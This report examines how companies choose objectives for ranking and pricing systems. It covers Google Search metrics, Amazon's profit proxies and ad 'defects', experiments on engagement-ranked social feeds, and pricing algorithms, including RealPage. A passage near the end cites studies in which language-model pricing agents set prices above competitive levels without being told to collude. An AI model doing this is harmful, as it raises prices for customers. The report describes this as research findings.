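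Gomes said he and Raghavan eventually agreed on a different metric, the "semantic user need". It groups similar queries from one visit, so someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" adds two queries but only one need. This removes much of the ambiguity, since better answers no longer lower the score. The metric still does not show whether people found what they wanted, because someone who gives up after one query adds as much as someone who gets the answer. Gomes said that it did not quite measure users' experience.

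Gomes and Raghavan were listed among the joint owners of the goal that lost its 2%, and changing the metric apparently required both of them. The Star reports that they met and agreed, though Gomes testified that he did not know whether it happened in a meeting. Both reported to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Thakur had wanted to take the dispute to Pichai, but none of these emails contains a decision from him. Raghavan took over Search a little more than a year after the draft, but the timing does not prove that the dispute had anything to do with it.

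Google replied publicly that its ads systems do not affect the unpaid results. In Where's Your Ed At's *In Response To Google*, Ed Zitron, a critic of the company, called this a play on semantics, because the emails show pressure on Search as a whole. Google and Zitron are talking about different things, since a revenue target can influence which product changes get launched even if advertisers' payments have no influence on the order of results. The emails are good evidence that revenue targets had this influence, and they do not contradict Google's statement about its ads systems. They also do not show that Google made its results worse on purpose, and Google has dismissed as "baseless speculation" a claim that its March 2019 ranking update undid earlier improvements.

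The Department of Justice used the documents to argue its own case, quoting the announcement on a slide headed "A Call For More Revenue". The trial was about whether Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, so the judge did not have to decide what Search should measure. Still, the record is better than for most disputes over a metric, because it includes whole threads and sworn testimony from a witness both sides could question.

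### Profit in Amazon's product search

Amazon's dispute was about adding profit to the ranking objective. The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019) cites people who worked on the project, who said that Amazon had mainly shown shoppers the most relevant and best-selling products for more than a decade. Retail executives, especially those responsible for Amazon's own brands, wanted the ranking to include "contribution profit", which is what a sale leaves after costs such as shipping and advertising.

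The search team, known as A9, objected that this broke the company's principle of putting the customer first. "The search engine should look for relevant items, not for more profitable items," one person told the Journal. Amazon's lawyers rejected an explicit profit term because they thought it could cause trouble similar to Google's. European regulators had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

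The executives then reportedly found an indirect way to bring profit into the ranking. A9 ran A/B tests of each proposed variable for several weeks and judged the results on a dashboard of metrics, such as units sold. In late 2018, Amazon added profitability to the dashboard. Engineers could now look for variables that correlated with profit, which one person called "proxies". The Journal's source would not identify them. A committee that approved additions to the ranking returned a variable to its engineers if it lowered the profit score, though a new variable also had to improve the other metrics.

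A ranking formula can therefore favour profit even if profit isn't one of its variables. Suppose engineers propose 100 variables and 50 of them raise unit sales. If half of those 50 also lower profit, a strict committee approves only 25. Someone who read the finished formula would see neither a profit term nor the 25 rejected variables, each of which would have helped shoppers find something they wanted to buy.

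An Amazon spokeswoman denied the central claim, telling the Journal that the company had not added profitability to its ranking criteria. The company said that it had considered long-term profitability for many years, as any rational store would, but did not base decisions on that metric alone. It cited a change that made same-day items easier to find, which it adopted even though it hurt profits. If that is true, the committee was less strict than the one in the example. The statement about ranking criteria could also be literally true, because the people who described the project said that profit was part of the test, not the formula.

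They did not know how much the change had helped Amazon's own brands, and it may have helped other companies' profitable products too. Nobody has published the dashboard or the committee's decisions, so this account rests on anonymous sources who mostly disliked the project. The chain of command is clearer. A9 once had its own chief executive, but by 2019 it reported to the head of retail, Doug Herrington, whose team had lobbied for the change the engineers opposed.

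### "Defects" in the results

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, sued Amazon in September 2023. The allegations below come from its complaint, and no court has yet ruled on whether they are true.

The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon used to put relevant, unpaid results first but later filled its shop with paid placements. According to passages in GeekWire from a less redacted version released that November, Amazon staff called irrelevant advertisements "defects", and Jeff Bezos, its founder and then chief executive, told executives to "accept more defects" because the advertising brought in billions of dollars. Vice quotes an executive's example, in which a search for water bottles produced buck urine in the first sponsored position. Fortune (2023) reports a claim that the number of advertisements from one mobile search rose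 fivefold within a year.

In an internal experiment described by Courthouse News, Amazon's engineers allegedly found that more advertisements led shoppers to buy less and abandon more searches. The team allegedly accepted this because advertising revenue "vastly outweighed" the harm in the short term.

If that is accurate, Amazon had measured the harm and decided it was worth it. Suppose an extra advertisement earns $30 per 1,000 searches and costs $12 in profit on lost sales. Even if the loss doubled to $24 over a year, as some effects of advertising did at Pandora, the advertisement would still be profitable, so a longer experiment might confirm the decision. This calculation counts shoppers' wasted time only if they buy less, and it counts the higher prices sellers pay for advertising as a gain.

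Amazon's spokesman called the claim about Bezos "grossly misleading and taken out of context" and denied the FTC's account of the studies. Context could matter a great deal, since we can't tell from three words spoken in a meeting how many defects Bezos had in mind or what he was comparing them with. The FTC selected the quotations, and most of the documents behind them are not public. Some may no longer exist. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon boosted junk ads, deleted messages to thwart antitrust probe, FTC says* reports that the FTC also alleges Amazon deleted internal communications to obstruct the investigation.

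In June 2026 the judge was still working through disputes over which documents the FTC and Amazon had to hand over, and asked both sides how to treat attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *FTC, Amazon Must Answer Attorney-Client Privilege Questions*. In October, Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported that the two sides had also argued over the trial date, after a California judge called the January start of another case against Amazon unrealistic. As of 30 November, the FTC's trial was due to begin in Seattle on 29 March 2027, before a judge without a jury (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*).

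The FTC and 22 states have separately sued Amazon over how it priced its advertisements. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reports their claim that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion. That case concerns what sellers paid for placement in the results, while the 2027 trial should test whether Amazon knowingly made those results worse for shoppers.

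## Independent experiments on engagement-ranked feeds

Outside researchers can find out what a company's feed ranking does without a leak, a lawsuit or the company's help. They can use a browser extension to copy the posts a feed is about to show, or to reorder them before the user sees them. These studies are far smaller than a company's own A/B tests, and they miss what people do in mobile apps. But the researchers choose which outcomes to measure, so they can study effects that a product team has little reason to examine, such as whether a feed makes people dislike supporters of the other party.

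### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of the feeds of 806 American Twitter users over about two weeks in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users choose whom to follow, so the difference between the two sets is roughly what the ranking adds to that choice. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and, for each one, rated the author's emotions and their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

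| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

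Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed to those in the chronological feed. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed, so engagement was a poor proxy for their preferences mainly on politics.

The audit covers one moment and only ten tweets from each feed, and participants had to read tweets they might have scrolled past. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit probably understates the ranking's effects, because the chronological feed already contains some of them: people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors learn what it promotes.

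*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) studied tweets from the weeks just before Milli and colleagues' audit and found that the ranking made tweets with no likes about 88% less visible. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found that people were much more likely to share posts about political opponents. A ranking that rewards shares would therefore tend to favour such posts, even if nobody intended it.

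Neither audit could vary Twitter's ranking. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, and a team led by the psychologist William Brady tested its own engagement ranking there. Northwestern IPR's *Detox for Social Media* reports that the team randomly assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds for two months around the 2024 presidential election. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of large platforms, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, according to Northwestern University (2026), gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic.

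Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that after the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one. They also came to think that Democrats and Republicans disliked each other more. The third feed reduced moralised and emotional content without making Bluesky less enjoyable. The experiment is good evidence of what an engagement objective does, though the team's imitation may differ from the formula X or Meta uses.

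### Facebook and Instagram without the ranking

If engagement ranking spreads hostility, removing it should make people less hostile. Academics working with Meta tested this during the 2020 election by randomly moving some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). The main attitude they measured was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

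People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. Their affective polarisation did not change significantly over periods of up to three months. Two companion experiments on Facebook had the same result. One removed reshared posts, and the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Andrew Guess discussed all three experiments in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

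People with the chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. Because all of these changed at once, the experiment can't show the effect of any single change.

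### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only one kind of content in the feed. In the summer of 2024, they used a language model to check the political posts in 1,256 people's X feeds as the feeds loaded. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties.

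The experiment lasted ten days, with no change to participants' feeds for the first three. For the next seven, some participants had hostile posts pushed far down their feeds, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, other participants saw 23% more hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | People in experiment | Warmth towards the other party afterwards | 95% interval |
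|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The intervals nearly reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing because the effects go in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts are the cause. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

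The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 preprint reports no significant change, and Piccardi and colleagues inferred that any effect would be small. But people shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A fall of more than a third would worry a product team, even if an experiment of this size could not distinguish it from chance. *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, The Decoder's report on the published version, describes slight falls in likes and time spent.

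The hostile posts also received no more engagement than moderate political posts. Political posts in general attracted engagement in this sample, so a feed ranked by engagement could spread hostility simply by showing more politics.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiments took people off a ranked feed they already used. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the reverse, moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its ranked feed or its chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of these people had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

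The effects below are in standard deviations, each compared with people who stayed on the feed they had started with.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
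| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on opinions are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

The difference between the columns looks real, although a significant effect in one and not the other does not prove it by itself. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching the ranking on moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. If switching it off simply reversed this, the effect would be −0.12. The published estimate is +0.02, and its P value implies a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal.

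Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Someone who later turned the ranking off would still follow those accounts.

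This fits the data, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the survey did not measure, such as having a stronger wish to control what they see.

The experiment tested X's whole system, not only its engagement objective. An older study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Neither study can establish whether the rightward lean came from users' clicks and replies or from something else in the system.

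### Outsiders' rankings on three platforms

The longest of these experiments put new rankings into real feeds for up to six months. In 2024 a group led by Jonathan Stray held a competition for rankings that might improve relations between political opponents. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested three winning entries and two rankings of their own. A browser extension applied them to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group within this sample kept the platforms' own rankings.

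| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones where a party's supporters take an unexpected view | Not significant |
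| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The combined result corresponds to a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Participants' general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change significantly.

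Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one outcome reaching the usual 5% significance level. The result on polarisation is more believable than that suggests, because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction and the experiment on hostile posts found an effect of similar size. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, but dropout was similar in all groups.

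Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Someone who used all three would spend 15 fewer seconds a day on them in total. The rise on X shows that a platform's existing ranking does not always maximise the time people spend there. This is less surprising because Twitter's 2023 formula put much more weight on replies than on time.

The paper's subtitle claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which was true of X but not of Facebook. People with the new rankings also scored slightly lower than the control group, by 0.038 standard deviations, on a four-question index of their experiences on social media. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the difference, possibly because they replaced posts from accounts people had chosen with posts from strangers, or because news is often unpleasant.

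### Why attitudes often stay the same

These results conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading a tweet, while the Facebook and Instagram surveys were about political parties in general. A post can make someone briefly angry without changing their opinion of the other party. In the experiment on hostile posts, people who saw fewer of them reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while using the feed, but afterwards there was no significant difference in the emotions they remembered from the week.

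The lasting effects are also small enough to miss. An experiment with only a final survey needs about 21,500 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.027 standard deviations 80% of the time. If it also has an earlier survey whose answers correlate with the final ones at 0.8, about 7,700 per group are enough. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the ranking on, their estimate of its effect on polarisation had an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03, so they could have missed an effect of 0.027.

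What people saw before an experiment may matter more than how long it lasted. A week without hostile posts changed people's feelings, while up to three months of a chronological feed did not, and six months of new rankings had no larger effect than that one week. Changing the sort order does not remove the opinions and followed accounts that someone has built up over ten years of using a ranked feed. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party loyalty may also change more slowly than opinions on current issues.

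The idea that a chronological feed is a poor alternative has better support. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources, and these effects could cancel each other out. Experiments that targeted hostile posts did find a change. However, the experiment on like-minded sources also reduced uncivil content and posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, and still had no effect on attitudes.

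The amount of politics in the feed may explain that. Only a small part of what people see on Facebook is explicitly about politics or news. Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose X feed was less than 5% political. In the remaining participants' feeds, 32% of posts were political and about 11% were hostile. Removing hostility does little for people who rarely see any, so results from heavy readers of politics on X probably overstate what the same change would do for a typical Facebook user.

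None of these experiments could test what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Suppose 30% of the political posts people see under an engagement ranking are hostile. If the platform removed the ranking for one user, 20% of the political posts that user sees would still be hostile, because authors have learned that hostile posts get more engagement. If the platform removed it for everyone and authors adjusted, the share might fall to 12%. An experiment on individual users would measure a drop of 10 percentage points, but the full effect would be a drop of 18.

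Facebook's internal documents suggest that authors respond to ranking changes, since publishers and political parties described changing their posts to suit MSI. For this reason, and because their extension did not work on phones, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects than they measured. This is plausible but untested. Testing it would require something like a platform changing its ranking in some countries before others, which only the company could do.

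### Asking people what they want to see

An obvious alternative to ranking a feed by engagement is to rank it by what users say they want. Economists call this their stated preference, as opposed to the revealed preference implied by their behaviour. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and built a feed from the top ten.

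This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's engagement feed. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, apparently because many people dislike hostility mostly when they are its target. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those produced by the engagement feed.

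Earlier research on Facebook had found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, unlike some racial or religious biases. If so, asking people to reflect will not remove it.

The sample of tweets also limits this result. Engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to pick. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not favour the reader's own side more. This small change works by adding a second goal that users had not asked for.

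People can also state their preferences about values instead of single posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranked feed with the values its users said they held and found a poor match. Some of the same researchers had already built controls that let people decide how much weight their feed gives to different values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments with 141 and 250 people, in which the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. These findings don't show whether people would still choose such a feed after a month.

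### The case for behaviour

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say, and with some reason. Milli and colleagues acknowledge in the version of their audit published in 2025 that stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, and that people may give the answer they think a researcher wants. Someone can easily say in a survey that they would like more long articles about pensions, but may not spend an evening reading them. Platforms also have far more data on behaviour than on survey answers.

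The experiments give this view some support, and they count against the claim that users hate ranked feeds. People used Facebook and Instagram less without the ranking. On X, 82% of the people who were switched to the ranked feed kept using the platform at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The engagement feed even did slightly better than the chronological one on users' stated preferences, when political and other posts were counted together.

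But some kinds of behaviour are better evidence of what people want than others. Stanford University (2026) reports that, in the study of X users' values, people were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. A person who replies angrily to a post wanted to answer it, but that is weak evidence that they want to see more posts like it. Returning to a platform is better evidence that a person finds it worth their time, though not proof, given Kleinberg and colleagues' model of inconsistent preferences.

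Engagement and stated preference measure different things, and a ranking could use both. The audit suggests giving stated preference more weight for political posts, where the two differ most. Neither measure includes a post's effect on anyone except its reader, which is why ranking by stated preference alone still left attacks on the other political side in the feed.

Of the ranking algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, "Diverse Approval" came closest to an objective that counts what both Republicans and Democrats value. It used a language model's predictions of what each group would like, rather than their own answers. It had no significant effect on polarisation and reduced the time people spent on X. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", which penalised hostility directly, reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience.

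## Pricing algorithms: simulations, market data and company cases

Profit is much easier to measure than satisfaction or meaningful contact, so a pricing system's objective often matches what its owner wants. Customers may still be worse off, and the owner can also lose if managers pursue a measure other than profit.

### How a pricing objective is written

Suppose a shop pays $8 for an item and sells 100 − 5 × price of them a week. The best price depends on what the shop's software maximises:

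| Objective | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold, without selling at a loss | $8 | 60 | $480 | $0 |
| Revenue | $10 | 50 | $500 | $100 |
| Profit | $14 | 30 | $420 | $180 |
| Margin per unit, with at least five sales | $19 | 5 | $95 | $55 |

A company could have good reasons for any of the first three. A new shop, for instance, may give up a year's profit to win customers. The last row shows why a margin target also needs a minimum number of sales. Without one, the software would raise the price until almost nobody bought the item.

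The company also has to choose a horizon. A common form of the objective is

value = Σ δᵗ × (price − cost) × units sold

where t counts periods from now, and δ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later profit count for less. If the periods are short, a harmless-looking δ can remove the future almost entirely. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that a factor of 0.99 per half hour gives profit a year away a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁷. Short experiments create a similar problem, as in Airbnb's pricing tests, where late bookings arrive after a brief test has ended.

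The choice of data also matters, especially data about rivals. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises what vendors say about their pricing software. They say it uses costs, sales, market conditions and competitors' prices to seek the highest profit, and that a large majority of their customers let it run without human intervention. A shop has an ordinary reason to track competitors' prices, since it may otherwise lose customers. But the same data allow a program to learn how rivals react when it changes its own price.

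### Simulated firms that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms, each of which used a learning program to set its prices. Each program's reward was its own firm's profit, (price − cost) × quantity, with a discount factor of 0.95 per period. It chose from 15 prices, based only on the two firms' prices in the previous period. The programs could not communicate, and their objectives did not include the other firm's profit.

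They learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much profit each action is likely to bring in each situation. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, which makes 3,375 cells. After each period, the program updated one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets. At first the programs chose prices at random, to gather experience. Over time they chose the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

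Calvano and colleagues measured "profit gain", which is 0% if the firms earn what they would under ordinary competition and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist that owned both. With two firms, it averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions. Under the paper's demand formula, a monopolist would earn about 51% more than the competing firms, so each firm earned about 44% more than it would have under competition. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

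Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, the programs could not punish a rival, and profits fell to slightly above the competitive level. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 cut the profit gain to 16%, and the spacing of the 15 prices could account for about 12 percentage points of that. So the programs could learn to compete, and did when later punishment was impossible or hardly counted.

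### How the programs punished a price cut

After two programs had settled on their prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow the strategies they had learned. The table shows the average response to one such cut in sessions where both programs had settled on 1.78. The cost was 1 and the competitive price was about 1.47.

| Period | Program forced to cut | Its rival |
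|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| 2 | About 1.58 | About 1.54 |
| 3 onwards | Gradual rise | Gradual rise |

In period 1 the cheating firm takes some of its rival's customers. In period 2 the rival cuts its price by about 13%. The cheating firm's program could return straight to 1.78, but it lowers its price again, even though the rival's period 1 price was still high. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the program has learned to anticipate the punishment. The price war usually ends after five to seven periods. Including the extra sales in period 1, the cheating firm loses 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut is unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

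Economists generally call this combination of high prices and punishment for undercutting "collusion", or "tacit collusion" if the firms never communicate. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that tacit coordination is generally lawful in the United States because a violation requires an agreement. In one case that did reach the courts, people selling posters on Amazon had agreed on prices and written code to apply them, whereas the simulated firms had made no agreement.

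### Learning time and realism

At mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices change once an hour. *Artificial Collusion* therefore argues that Q-learning reaches collusion only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 periods away counts for 0.6% of the same profit today, so a firm with that objective would gain almost nothing from prices that rise after 100,000 periods.

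Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train software offline before using it. They tested the second point by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. So offline training would shorten the learning period after launch but not eliminate it.

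Frick tried a more modern method that, after each result, also adjusts its estimates for similar prices. These programs could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. That is much shorter than 97 years, but still a long time for a retailer to wait. In 36% of the cases tested, the punishment the programs had learned made a price cut unprofitable.

Language models might be quicker because they don't start with an empty table. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. However, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between such agents make high prices harder to sustain. A less patient agent, for example, has more to gain from undercutting the other.

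Real markets also differ from the simulated ones in ways that mostly make collusion harder. *Artificial Collusion* objects that the simulated competitors commit to the same algorithm and start using it at the same time. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. When Calvano and colleagues let an extra firm enter and leave the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and undercutting was often profitable.

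People can also interfere with collusion by pricing algorithms. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in a laboratory experiment could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. They often overrode it or undercut its prices, and fewer used it as the experiment went on. The experiment found only limited evidence that the option led to collusion. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the vendors are right that most of their customers don't override the software, the participants behaved differently from real users.

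### Petrol prices in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public body in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred adoption from the prices.

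They looked for a sudden, lasting change in four behaviours: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to changes in crude oil prices and in local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, which fits the date the software went on sale.

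Stations that buy software may also have better managers or be on busier roads. To separate the software's effect from such differences, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it, assuming that headquarters made adoption cheaper for reasons unrelated to any one station. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, report that adoption raised margins by about 15% when estimated this way.

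An average can't show whether the software weakened competition or just predicted demand better. Better predictions also benefit stations without local competitors, so comparing types of market is more informative. The first three rows below come from a 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues, and the last comes from Clark and Ershov's summary of the later version.

| Local market | Change in margin |
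|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | Not significant |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | +38% |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost +40% |

In the draft, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. These stations also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations.

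The main weakness is that nobody observed the software. The draft used three markers instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9%. The definition clearly affects these headline numbers, although it hardly changes the gap between one adopter and two. A brand's headquarters might also have introduced a new pricing policy along with the software, in which case the software's estimated effect would include the effect of the policy. The researchers also could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. If they had, the shared vendor could coordinate their prices without any learning.

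The timing partly fits the simulations. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations adopted the software, which suggests that the software had to learn first. But a year has only 8,760 hours, about a sixth of the time Frick's simulated programs needed, so the stations' software must have learned faster or raised margins in some other way.

### RealPage: one vendor and many landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the owners of apartment buildings. Many of its customers compete with each other, so the recommendations could factor in the profits of competing landlords, which a landlord setting rents alone would ignore.

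Suppose a landlord has 100 apartments let at $1,500 a month. Raising the rent by $60 would drive away five tenants and cut monthly revenue from $150,000 to $148,200. A landlord acting alone should therefore leave the rent unchanged. But if three of the five tenants move to empty apartments in competing buildings that use the same pricing software, those buildings gain $4,500 a month, and the group gains $2,700 overall. Software that maximised the group's revenue would recommend the increase. If it did so for every building, all the landlords could earn more, since tenants would have fewer cheap places to go.

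*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites a study by Calder-Wang and Kim, which found that a common pricing algorithm in rental housing takes competitors' profits into account. The problem may extend beyond rents, because the paper's own data on large batteries that sell power in Australia show that a few software providers bid for many competitors.

The Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, two years after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The department alleged, in a complaint quoted by Common Dreams, that competing landlords agreed to share nonpublic information about rents and lease terms to train and run RealPage's software. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the government also alleged that the software had features designed to restrain price cuts and that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors exchanged sensitive information. Prosecutors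 said one landlord told RealPage that it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. One landlord's experience doesn't show how rents would have changed without the software. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

RealPage and the Department of Justice proposed a settlement in November 2025. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists most of the terms. In a court filing, the department explains the difference between training a model and using it to recommend a rent.

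| Activity | Proposed rule for RealPage |
|---|---|
| Recommending rents | No nonpublic data from competing properties, with limited exceptions |
| Training models | Only nonpublic data at least 12 months old, and none from active leases |
| Estimating local effects | No area smaller than a state |
| Software features | Remove or redesign any that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices |
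| Contact with landlords | No surveys to collect sensitive data, and no discussion of pricing strategies at meetings about the software |

Real Estate News reported in *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) that RealPage would also accept a court-appointed monitor but pay no financial penalty. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the 12-month rule is stricter than federal guidance withdrawn in 2023, which treated data more than three months old as unlikely to cause concern.

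Fisher (2026), in *Closing Costs*, questioned whether the settlement's terms would stop competitors' prices from aligning. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, objected that landlords can also fix prices using public data. The simulations partly support this objection, since the programs in them had only each other's past prices as data. The settlement restricts the software's data and features but not what it may maximise.

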